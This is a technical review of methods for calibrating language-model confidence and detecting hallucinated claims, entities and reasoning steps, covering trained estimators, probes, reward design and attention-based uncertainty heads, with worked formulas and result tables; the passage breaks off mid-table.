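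*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, similarly describes adapter training of this kind as often strong on ECE but not consistently ahead on AUROC. Their alternative keeps the model frozen. It makes small, deliberately disruptive changes to the final hidden states of the answer's tokens, measures how the model's output responds, and gives those measurements to a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct. Their description of adapter training is not neutral, since they are introducing a competing method, but it fits the modest average AUROC reported above.

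### Whether stronger models make training unnecessary

Kapoor and colleagues also found that, without training, the ECE of the true-or-false question and of stated confidence on open-ended MMLU did not fall as accuracy rose across LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models. The AUROC rose slightly, but even the best model without a trained estimator was far behind LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the models with one.

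They offer a reason to expect this. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, so a model that imitated them perfectly would express poorly calibrated confidence on those tasks too. The argument applies to confidence that the model puts into words, but less clearly to the true-or-false question, where confidence is measured from the model's probabilities for two options.

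Stated confidence has stayed poor in newer and larger models. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), average stated confidence was about 95 to 99% for eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The true-or-false question looks better on newer models. Terven and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.779 from it with Qwen3-14B before training, and their adapter still raised it.

### What a thousand graded answers buys

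Because graded answers can be expensive, Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on sets ranging from 200 examples to the full 20,000 or so, and tested them on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the untrained true-or-false question and ten-sample agreement. More data kept improving both ECE and AUROC, but each further example helped less after about 5,000. They give the values only in a chart, and its caption describes 1,000 examples as almost as valuable as 20,000.

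The abstract summarizes this as a thousand graded examples being enough to outperform baseline methods. That result compares training with untrained alternatives, averaged over three models, and leaves several questions open.

The 1,000 examples came from the same mixture of 16 datasets as the full set. The experiment did not test a narrower sample, such as 1,000 answers about a single subject. A small training set could also do better or worse than the curve by luck. The chart's shading shows how much results vary between MMLU subjects, not how much they would vary between draws of 1,000 examples.

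The number of wrong answers matters as well as the total. A model that is right 45% of the time makes 550 mistakes in 1,000 answers. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50, and would need to answer 11,000 questions to make 550. The weaker models in the data-size experiment made many mistakes, but current models make few on many standard question sets. Training an estimator for a strong model might therefore require grading far more than a thousand answers, or choosing harder questions, which would change the data the estimator learns from.

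The choice of questions can affect calibration even when the number of graded answers is fixed. In *Calibration-Tuning*, the ECE was 12.1% when the graded answers came from datasets the model had not seen during its question-answering training, and 13.2% when they came from datasets it had seen. One plausible reason is that a model answers familiar questions unusually well, so its mistakes on them are less typical of its mistakes elsewhere, but the paper does not test this. The difference is small and comes from one model.

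Temperature scaling and testing also require graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 for temperature scaling, twice the size of the training set in question, though it could probably manage with fewer because it fits a single number. Testing takes more still, because ECE is biased upward on small test sets. Suppose an estimator is perfectly calibrated and its estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 test answers in ten bins, each bin holds 100 answers, and chance alone puts the accuracy in a bin a few points away from its average confidence. The measured ECE then averages about 0.03, even though the true error is zero. With 200 test answers, it averages about 0.07.

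A team with 1,000 graded answers can't use all of them for training. If it keeps 200 for testing, it can detect a badly calibrated estimator, such as one with an ECE of 0.30, but it can't tell a good one from a mediocre one.

### An informal trial on phi-4

*Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of Nous Research, a developer of open models, reports a less encouraging trial on phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The design is close to LoRA + Prompt, with "A" for no and "B" for yes. The adapter was trained on about 20,000 examples from a mix of datasets that excluded the test set. The post's author calls the results preliminary and "not substantially better than baselines".

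The post gives its results only as a plot and omits the training settings, so it is weak evidence by itself. It still deserves some weight because people rarely write up a method that gave them no clear gain, which means published papers probably overstate how reliably a method works.

One possible explanation is how the trial labelled its data. Three automatic checks graded each answer: ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer; a language model acting as judge; and AlignScore, which scores factual consistency between two texts. The dataset kept only answers on which all three agreed. This removes many mislabelled answers, but it also removes correct answers in unusual wording, because ROUGE-L fails an answer that shares no words with the reference even if a good judge would pass it. The adapter therefore trains mostly on clear cases, although people often need the most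 help with unclear ones.

Another possibility is that the phi-4 trial skipped a step. The post does not mention temperature scaling. It mentions the penalty that keeps the adapted model close to the original, but only as a feature of Kapoor and colleagues' method, so it is unclear whether the trial used one. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, leaving out the penalty nearly tripled the ECE but lowered the AUROC by only 1.4 points. A missing penalty could therefore explain poor calibration on phi-4, but probably not poor discrimination.

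The baselines may also have been harder to beat on phi-4 than on the models of 2023. This can't be true of every newer model, because Terven and colleagues found an improvement on Qwen3-14B with the same kind of adapter and fewer than half as many examples. However, they tested on new trivia questions from the same kind of data as the training set, whereas the phi-4 trial tested on a dataset outside its training mix. The phi-4 training set may also have contained few wrong answers, or the trial may have used poor settings. The post gives no evidence that favors one of these explanations over the others.

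### Training the model to write its confidence

The main alternative is to train the model to state its confidence in the text of its reply, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. Wang and colleagues point out the practical advantage of getting the confidence in the same generation as the answer. This requires no second pass or access to the model's hidden states. The drawback is that training changes the model that writes the answers.

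Training can take many more graded answers when the target confidence is the share of sampled answers that are correct, because every sample has to be graded. Cacioli's sampling required 20,000 grades for at most 2,000 training examples, and Wang and colleagues' required about 1.85 million. Grading on this scale is feasible in mathematics, where a program can check the result, but not where a doctor or lawyer has to read each answer.

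Two papers from 2026 reduce the grading needed by using a probe as the teacher. A probe needs only one grade per answer and can then give each answer a target between 0 and 1. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* fits a linear probe to the model's hidden states and uses LoRA to train the model to write the probe's estimate. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on seven of the eight models, while the models' stated confidence before training was near its maximum. After training, the stated confidence of the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

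The result was stable across six random seeds per model. The AUROC was 0.836 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.801 for a Qwen model with 7 billion and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, with standard deviations of about 0.01 to 0.02. At 70 billion parameters, the method needed two stages of training and closed only 66% of the gap. Reaching even that figure required using the model's probabilities over the possible confidence tokens instead of the number it writes. On school mathematics problems, these probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.862 and, after rescaling, an ECE of 0.042.

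*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The experiments use four sets of factual questions and two model families with up to 14 billion parameters. A linear probe estimates confidence from the hidden state just before the answer, and this estimate replaces the confidence the model wrote at the end of its text. A base model of the same family then trains on the edited texts. The probe was far better calibrated than the original written confidence, and the trained model could state calibrated confidence without the probe.

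On the Qwen models, targets from the probe worked better than targets from the share of correct samples, mainly because they ranked the answers better. The paper also reports that neither the probe nor the trained model detects errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Agreement between samples misses these errors too.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence in some ways even when the training signal isn't about correctness. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes LoRA training on a choice between answering a question and delegating it. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence agreed better with the uncertainty in its direct answers, although the training had never included confidence labels. This agreement is different from calibration, because a model can accurately report that it is certain of a wrong answer.

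Reinforcement learning dispenses with confidence targets altogether. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2p - p^2$ when the answer is correct and $-p^2$ when it is wrong, where $p$ is the stated confidence. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

$$r = c - (p - c)^2$$

The reward is therefore 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's Brier score. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

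$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)\,p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = q$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average and stating 0.9 loses 0.27. At $p = q$ the expected reward is $q^2$, so a model that is honest about its confidence still gains by answering more accurately. The incentive to be accurate weakens when confidence is low, however, because raising $q$ by a small amount raises the expected reward by $2p$ times that amount.

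Guo and colleagues trained a model with this reward on factual reasoning questions and compared it with the original.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Always stating a confidence of 0.358, the trained model's accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model's score is 0.166, well below that, so it learned to separate right answers from wrong ones and did not just lower its confidence everywhere. Guo and colleagues report an ECE for the untrained model that is lower than its overconfidence gap of 0.523. If the gap is average confidence minus accuracy, the ECE on the same answers can't be lower than the gap, so the two figures must use different definitions or different answers. The improvement is large in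 either case.

They also describe the update as shifting probability among replies the model could already produce. This matches the problem Wang and colleagues found with confidence values that a model almost never writes.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with written confidence in forecasting. It focuses mainly on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to predict world events. The model reasons about news articles and gives a forecast with a probability. The probes read hidden states from the middle of the model over the whole chain of reasoning and combine them into a single estimate, for example by averaging over all tokens. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the written probability.

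The model stays frozen, so the probe gets its better calibration from information that the model already has but does not put into its stated number. The probes also beat written confidence on two other frozen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For those two models, training took 11,835 graded forecasts, three for each of 3,945 questions, with a further 1,930 for choosing between probes and 2,960 for testing. Sarfati and colleagues were not looking for the smallest number that would work.

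However, the written probability in that study is a weaker baseline than it could be. Sarfati and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a plain right-or-wrong reward can worsen calibration even as it improves accuracy, because it penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one. Guo and colleagues' reward addresses this problem, and their model's written confidence reached an ECE of 0.049. The models and questions differ too much to rank 0.044 against 0.049, but both are well below the 10.8% average that Kapoor and colleagues reported for the models of 2023.

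## Scoring each claim from the model's attention maps

Kapoor and colleagues' estimators give one number to a whole answer, which works for an exam question but not for a biography. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B for biographies of 100 famous people. The biographies contained 2,234 separate claims, 27% of them false, so an average biography had about 16 true claims and six false ones. Nearly every biography would count as incorrect if graded as a whole, and a reader wouldn't know which claims to distrust.

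Shelmanov and colleagues instead train an uncertainty head that scores each claim separately. A claim is a single checkable statement, such as that a singer has won 20 Grammy Awards, together with the tokens in the answer that express it. One sentence can contain several claims. The head outputs the probability that a claim is false; a fluent but false claim is usually called a hallucination.

### Labelling claims

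Training data must contain the model's own mistakes, because invented errors can differ from them. Shelmanov and colleagues prompted the model to write biographies of fairly famous people, about whom it gets most claims right but still makes errors, rather than writing false claims themselves.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, split each biography into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or, if it was too general to check, unknown. It wrote out its reasoning about each claim, then reduced that to one word in a second step. This gave substantially better labels than asking for the one word directly.

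For Mistral 7B, the 3,300 training biographies contained 57,671 claims, or about 17 each. Labelling the claims cost about $100, less than a fifth of a cent per claim. Claims from the same biography are not independent, though. If a model knows little about a person, it will probably get many claims about that person wrong, so these claims provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

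The low price also depends on using GPT-4o to judge whether claims are true. Kapoor and colleagues' grader compared each answer with a reference answer, but the description of this pipeline mentions no reference text, so the labels can be no better than GPT-4o's own knowledge. GPT-4o labelled the test biographies the same way, so the test can't reveal GPT-4o's systematic mistakes. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may introduce cultural or linguistic biases, and suggest using a stronger model or several models together.

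### From attention weights to a score

For each answer token, the head receives the attention weights from that token to the few tokens just before it, from the language model's attention heads in each layer. It also receives the log-probabilities of the model's most likely tokens at that point. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The best window for this model was the two preceding tokens, which gives up to 2,048 attention weights per token.

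A small network compresses these inputs into a shorter vector for each token. The head then adds one of two learned marker vectors to each token's vector, depending on whether the token belongs to the claim being scored. Suppose the answer contains the sentence "She was born in Texas and has won 20 Grammy Awards." To score the claim about the awards, the head adds one marker to the tokens of "has won 20 Grammy Awards" and the other to all other tokens. To score the claim about Texas, it uses the same inputs but adds the first marker to the tokens of that claim instead.

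The marked vectors go through a small transformer with one or two layers, which lets the vectors of the claim's tokens take in information from the surrounding text. The head then averages the vectors of the claim's tokens and feeds the average to a two-layer classifier, which outputs the probability of error. Training uses binary cross-entropy and leaves the language model frozen.

### The lookback ratio

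The idea that attention can reveal errors predates this design. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied cases where the correct facts are in the prompt, for example in an article to be summarized, but the model still gets them wrong. They suspected that such errors occur when a model attends less to the article and more to its own recent text. For a single attention head, at the point where the model writes a given token, the lookback ratio is

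$$R = \frac{m_{\text{prompt}}}{m_{\text{prompt}} + m_{\text{answer}}}$$

where $m_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average attention weight per token of the prompt and $m_{\text{answer}}$ the average per token written so far. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and the model has written 50. If an attention head puts 80% of its attention on the prompt, the averages are 0.0016 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.29. If it puts 40% on the prompt, they are 0.0008 and 0.012, and the ratio falls to 0.06.

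LLaMA-2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, each of which gives one ratio per token. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a stretch of text and feed the averages to a logistic regression, which predicts whether the stretch is factual. They trained it on ratios from the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, using 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about a document, with GPT-4o marking the false passages. GPT-4o's annotations were 97% consistent with human judgement on 70 of the summaries.

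They compared the ratios with a classifier trained on hidden states, scoring eight tokens at a time. When both were trained on question answering, the classifier that used layer 28 reached an AUROC of 0.973 on held-out question-answering examples, against 0.871 for the ratios. On summaries, the classifier fell to 0.577 and the ratios to 0.661. The classifier did better on the task it was trained on but had learned more that was specific to that task. The gap was smaller when the annotations already marked where each passage began and ended. The classifier then scored 0.914 on question answering and 0.836 on summaries, against 0.912 and 0.853 for the ratios.

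The ratio is still in use. *LEMON* (2026), which monitors language models for misbehaviour through their attention maps, describes the same feature. It defines the attention to new text as zero for the first token, because nothing has been written yet.

Shelmanov and colleagues kept the raw attention weights because the ratio loses information. It combines attention to the token just before the current one with attention to every other token written so far, although the nearest tokens turn out to be the most informative. The ratio is also less suited to their task, because a request for a biography contains little besides a name and gives the model no facts to look back to.

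### Results on biographies

The table gives the PR-AUC on biographies of people not used in training, with false claims as the positive class. Mistral 7B made many more errors than Gemma 2 9B, so the two columns have different baselines and are not comparable.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the claim's text | 0.41 | 0.18 |
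| Average uncertainty over next tokens | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Lookback ratios with logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Factoscope inputs | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The first four methods after guessing need no training. The best of them, claim-conditioned probability, uses a second model to set aside uncertainty about a claim's wording rather than its content. Every trained method did better than it on both models. Factoscope, an earlier method, tracks how the model's preferred tokens change from layer to layer. Shelmanov and colleagues gave its inputs to a head with the same transformer design as their own, so the gap between Factoscope and the last row comes from the inputs and not from a weaker network.

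A PR-AUC of 0.66 means that precision, averaged over all levels of recall, is about two-thirds. Most flagged claims would therefore be false, but the method would also flag some true claims and miss some false ones. The test covers 100 biographies and the paper reports no error bars, so the 0.05 gap with Factoscope on Mistral 7B is weak evidence by itself. The larger gap on Gemma supports the same ranking.

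The heads also did better than untrained methods on most topics and languages that they had not been trained on.

### Attention weights against hidden states

To compare inputs more directly, Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same head on different sets of inputs for Mistral 7B, tuning the training settings separately for each set. They measured PR-AUC on validation biographies.

| Inputs to the head | PR-AUC |
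|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |
| Factoscope inputs | 0.588 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states to the best set of inputs lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.589. The head still had all its earlier inputs, so the drop must come from training, and Shelmanov and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes over the data, while those that used attention sometimes showed no overfitting after ten.

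Hidden states encode a lot about the subject of the text, so a head could learn, for example, that claims about a particular footballer are usually false, which wouldn't help it judge claims about anyone else. The number of inputs may also contribute, since the hidden states of all 32 layers contain 131,072 numbers per token, 64 times as many as the attention weights with a window of two.

In a small number of the language model's attention heads, Shelmanov and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a token's attention to the one before it and whether the token belonged to a false claim. The correlation was positive in some of these heads and negative in others, while most heads showed almost none. It was strongest for attention to the immediately preceding token, and the most informative layers were in the middle of the model.

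In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. They asked the model what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. It answered "a falcon", but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 normally gave high weight to the preceding token, but that weight dropped sharply at the word "falcon". Over many questions, the weights differed between right and wrong answers only for the two nearest tokens, and averaging all the attention heads in a layer hid most of the difference.

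One proposed explanation is that a model attends to the preceding token when the next word follows naturally from it, and relies more on general expectations when it is making something up. This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is correlational, and it doesn't account for the attention heads whose weights rise with errors.

Their detector uses the pattern without any graded answers. In each layer, it picks the attention head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token $i$ from the token's probability $P_i$, the weight $a_i$ on the preceding token, and that token's own confidence:

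$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Suppose α is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.9 and the preceding token's confidence is 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the token's confidence is 0.69. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.49, even though the token's probability is still 0.9. The method averages the negative logarithms of the confidence values over the answer and takes the highest average across layers.

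The method adds less than 1% to computing time, and it outperformed the other methods Vazhentsev and colleagues compared it with across twelve datasets and nine models. But it gives one score for the whole answer, and converting that score into a probability of being correct requires graded answers.

### Running cost

Shelmanov and colleagues' head has about 10 million parameters and takes 40 MB of GPU memory, which is small next to a model with seven billion parameters. In a test on 800 texts with 18,852 claims, the head added 4.9% to the total time for writing and scoring, compared with the fastest method, which uses only probabilities the model computes anyway. Claim-conditioned probability added 8.6% and needed 1,546 MB for its second model. Developing a head takes about 150 GPU-hours on average, including the search for training settings.

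The 4.9% does not include splitting the answer into claims, which GPT-4o did in the experiments. Shelmanov and colleagues expect that a small model trained for the job could do this with negligible overhead, but they did not measure it. They also released heads that score individual tokens, which do not require splitting the answer into claims.

A head of this kind needs the language model's attention weights, so a user who can only send text to a model and receive text back can't add one. The published heads are for open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2.

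### Scoring steps of reasoning

Newer models often write out a long series of steps before answering, and one wrong step can make later ones wrong. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) adapted the design to score these steps instead of claims, using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Phi-4. They told the models to write each step on its own line or, for models that reason freely, treated each sentence as a step, so they did not need another model to find the steps.

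For training, each model wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. Either the model itself or DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, then judged every step, given the correct final answer. Labelling cost $200, and training took four GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1's judgements were 95% accurate on a sample of steps that people had also graded, and about 90% accurate on other kinds of task.

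The main alternative to these heads is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge steps from their text. The ones that Ni and colleagues tested have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, up to 810 times as many as the heads. The table gives the PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps that Qwen3-8B made on three sets of mathematics problems. The heads in the table were trained on the model's own labels.

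| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.129 |
| Semantic entropy, the best untrained signal | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.182 |
| Head with attention weights and token scores | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 | 0.461 |
| Head with hidden states | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.264 | 0.498 |
| Best process reward model | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.514 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, did little better than guessing at finding wrong steps, while the heads came close to the best process reward model. Heads trained on the model's own labels did slightly better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 had labelled the test steps. So a team that has the correct final answers may not need a stronger model for grading.

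Here hidden states did better than attention weights, the reverse of the result on biographies. They also did better on planning problems and general questions, which were not in the training data. The two studies differ in model, task and amount of data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Training on about 32,000 solutions may have given the head enough variety to avoid the overfitting seen with 3,300 biographies. Or a mathematical error may depend more on the content of a step, which the hidden states represent and the attention weights reflect only indirectly. Until someone tests these explanations, it makes sense to train a head on each kind of input and compare them on held-out data.

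### Whether the scores are probabilities

PR-AUC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Shelmanov and colleagues chose their training settings by PR-AUC and report no calibration measure. Their results therefore show that the heads rank claims well, but not whether a claim with a score of 0.7 is false 70% of the time.

There is also a specific reason to doubt that it is. False claims are much rarer than true ones, so researchers often give them more weight in the loss to stop the head from learning mainly from true claims. With binary cross-entropy, this changes the value that the head should output. Suppose a share $q$ of the claims that look alike to the head are false, and each false claim counts $w$ times in the loss. The average loss is then lowest at

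$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}$$

instead of at $p = q$. The weight multiplies the odds of error by $w$. If $w$ is 4.64, a claim with a 5% chance of being false gets a score of 0.20, one with an 18% chance gets 0.50, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.82. The order stays the same, so PR-AUC does not reveal the shift.

If the weight $w$ is known, dividing the odds by $w$ corrects for it, at least approximately. Temperature scaling alone can't make this correction, but the two-number correction that Terven and colleagues used can. Shelmanov and colleagues list the weight on false claims among their most important settings, but leave its value out of the table of chosen settings.

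*Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two Persian medical models with eight billion parameters each. The researchers had reason not to rely on agreement between repeated answers. The model Med-Gemma answered 168 questions from a medical entrance exam five times each and gave the same answer to each question all five times, but only 37.5% of its answers were right.

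To train the heads, they had the models answer 1,600 Persian medical questions and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label the claims, of which about 18% were false. False claims had a weight of 4.64 for the head of Gaokerena-V, a model trained mainly for medical knowledge, and 4.53 for the head of Gaokerena-R, trained mainly for reasoning. They describe the method as giving a "calibrated per-claim signal", but they measured accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall), AUROC and PR-AUC, none of which measures calibration.

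| Test on 50 answers | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 21.0% | 17.5% |
| PR-AUC | 0.482 | 0.465 |
| AUROC | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Precision of flags | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Recall | 58.2% | 80.8% |

Both heads rank claims far better than guessing, but their precision suggests that they are not calibrated. If the cut-off for flagging a claim is 0.5, the usual default, at least half of the claims flagged by a calibrated head should be false. Here, 45% of the claims flagged by the first head and 30% of those flagged by the second were false. With only 50 test answers, the first figure could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be. The weights would lead us to expect both figures, since a score of 0.5 should correspond to about an 18% chance of error.

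The two heads also use the scale differently. Their AUROCs are almost equal, but one flags about 27% of all claims and the other about 48%. Ghassabi and colleagues attribute this to when each training run stopped, since both runs moved between flagging fewer and more claims from one pass over the data to the next. They recommend choosing the cut-off according to how many claims people have time to check. This is good advice for sorting claims, but it doesn't change the scores themselves, so a doctor who saw "70% likely to be false" beside a claim would still be misled.

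However, weighted training can produce well-calibrated scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small networks on the last-layer hidden states of six reasoning models to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. Most of the answers were correct, so they weighted correct and incorrect answers by the ratio between the two classes. They multiplied the weight by a second factor tuned on held-out data, and measured calibration separately. The ECE was below 0.10 in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, 0.10 in three, and between 0.13 and 0.14 in the other three. Calibration was much worse on some datasets not used in training.

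*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its scores in a separate stage. Its head takes the hidden states of a model's whole chain of reasoning and, much like Shelmanov and colleagues' head, adds a learned marker to the tokens of the final conclusion. It outputs a raw confidence that the conclusion is correct. A second component adjusts this confidence using evidence about whether the reasoning steps support each other and the conclusion. Isotonic regression then replaces each score with the observed frequency of correct answers among nearby scores, without ever giving a higher score a lower probability.

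Yu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC and a relative reduction of up to 45% in ECE over earlier methods. Because the AUROC figure is an average and the ECE figure is a maximum, we can't use them to tell how much more calibration improved than ranking did. The adjustment also uses another language model's verdict on each reasoning step, which takes more computation than a head that only uses signals the model has already computed.

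## Flagging false names and numbers as the text is written

Shelmanov and colleagues' head can score a claim only after another model has identified which tokens express it, and that model needs at least the finished sentence. By then the reader has seen the claim, and the language model may already be relying on it in what it writes next. Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained heads that score every token as the model writes it. These heads detect fabricated entities, such as a wrong person, organisation, date, quantity or citation, rather than false claims in general.

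### Why entities suit live detection

An entity is a short run of consecutive tokens, so a label on the entity also applies to its tokens. The words of a claim are often spread across a sentence and shared with other claims. In "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and another in 1911", the claim about the second prize depends on words at both ends of the sentence, some of which also belong to the claim about the first. The dates 1903 and 1911 are separate, and a head can score each one as soon as it appears.

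Most uncertainty methods score whole sentences or paragraphs, so they can't identify which part is wrong. *HalluEntity*, a dataset with error labels on individual entities, responds to this problem. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) says that extracting claims after the text is written causes a delay and disrupts the alignment between labels and tokens.

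### Labels from a model with web search

The training text consists of long answers that the models wrote. Many of the prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of requests for detailed factual answers. Because the models often gave vague replies to LongFact prompts, Obeso and colleagues wrote LongFact++, a set ten times larger. It contains specific questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for research summaries with references, and 500 questions about well-known American court cases. The models often refused to discuss less famous cases, and a refusal contains almost nothing for a detector to learn from.

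Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then checked each answer. It extracted the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity had to exist and fit its context, so a date counted as an error if the event happened in another year. In one model's test answers, half of the entities were at most five tokens long, and nine in ten were at most 13.

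The checking model sometimes reported an entity that the answer didn't contain, such as an investment by a firm that the text never mentioned. A program therefore discarded every entity that did not match the answer word for word. This removed invented entities, but it couldn't correct a wrong label on a real one.

Obeso and colleagues tested the labels in two main ways. In the first, people checked 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the model's labels, and their judgments matched the labels 84% of the time. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. This test also covers only the entities that the model extracted, so it can't show how many errors the model overlooked.

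In the second test, a language model rephrased Wikipedia text as conversation and planted 904 mistakes in 100 passages, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labelling pipeline found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It never labelled a planted error as supported, so it missed the other 175 because it had not extracted them at all. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text. Obeso and colleagues warn that real errors are probably harder to label, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

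### What the labelling errors do

When the pipeline overlooks an error, training treats the error's tokens as ordinary text, and the head learns not to flag them. To limit this effect, the training loss gives much more weight to tokens inside labelled entities than to all other tokens, so flagging an overlooked error adds only a small penalty.

Wrong flags on sound entities raise the scores. Suppose a group of entities look alike to the head and a share $q$ of them are false. If the pipeline flags all the false ones and 15.8% of the sound ones at random, the share with a "false" label is

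$$q + 0.158\,(1-q)$$

and a head that learns these labels perfectly will output that value. It gives 0.16 to entities that are never wrong, 0.20 to those with a 5% chance of being wrong, and 0.58 to those with a 50% chance. The ranking survives, but the scores overstate how often the model is wrong.

The same labels also distort the test results. Among 1,000 entities, 200 of them false, the pipeline would flag those 200 and 126 of the 800 correct ones. A flawless detector, which gives 1 to every false entity and 0 to every correct one, would have a measured AUROC of only 0.81, because it gives the 126 wrongly flagged entities the same score as the 674 unflagged ones.

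The best head still reached an AUROC of 0.90 against labels of this kind. This could be because the pipeline made fewer mistakes on the real answers, or because more than a fifth of the entities were false. The pipeline's mistakes may also follow a pattern, such as flagging obscure but genuine references, which the head learned. In that case, repeating the mistakes would raise the head's AUROC.

Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, relabelled 224 answers in a test that gives some evidence against this last explanation. Measured against Opus's labels, the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter model's head rose from 0.910 to 0.923, and that of the 70-billion-parameter model's head rose from 0.933 to 0.941. A head that had mainly learned Sonnet's labelling tendencies should have done worse. The evidence is limited because both labelling models come from Anthropic and may share tendencies.

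### One score for each token

The simpler of the two designs is a linear classifier on a frozen model. If $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at the chosen layer, the head computes

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

where the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are the only things that training changes. The score $p_i$ estimates the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity. Obeso and colleagues place the head 95% of the way up the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, two open models from Meta. The model computes these hidden states anyway in order to choose the next token, so scoring adds almost no work.

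The other design adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the head and trains them together with it. Kapoor and colleagues switched their adapters off while the model answered, but a live detector needs them on while the model is writing, so they can change the text unless a penalty limits the change.

### A loss that looks for the telling token

The evidence of an error is often in only part of a false entity. This is a problem for the obvious way to train the head, which is to apply binary cross-entropy to every token and label each token of a false entity 1. Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 2002" when the correct year is 2001, and the text splits into the tokens "born", "in", "200" and "2". Only the last token is wrong. When the model writes "born", it has not yet written the year, and the same word comes before correct years just as often.

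Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}}$$

The first is the loss on each token. The second compares only the highest score in each entity with the entity's label. The weight $\omega$ rises during training, so the emphasis moves from the first loss to the second.

Here is how the losses treat the false year if the head reacts only to the last digit:

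| Token | born | in | 200 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the token | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.11 |

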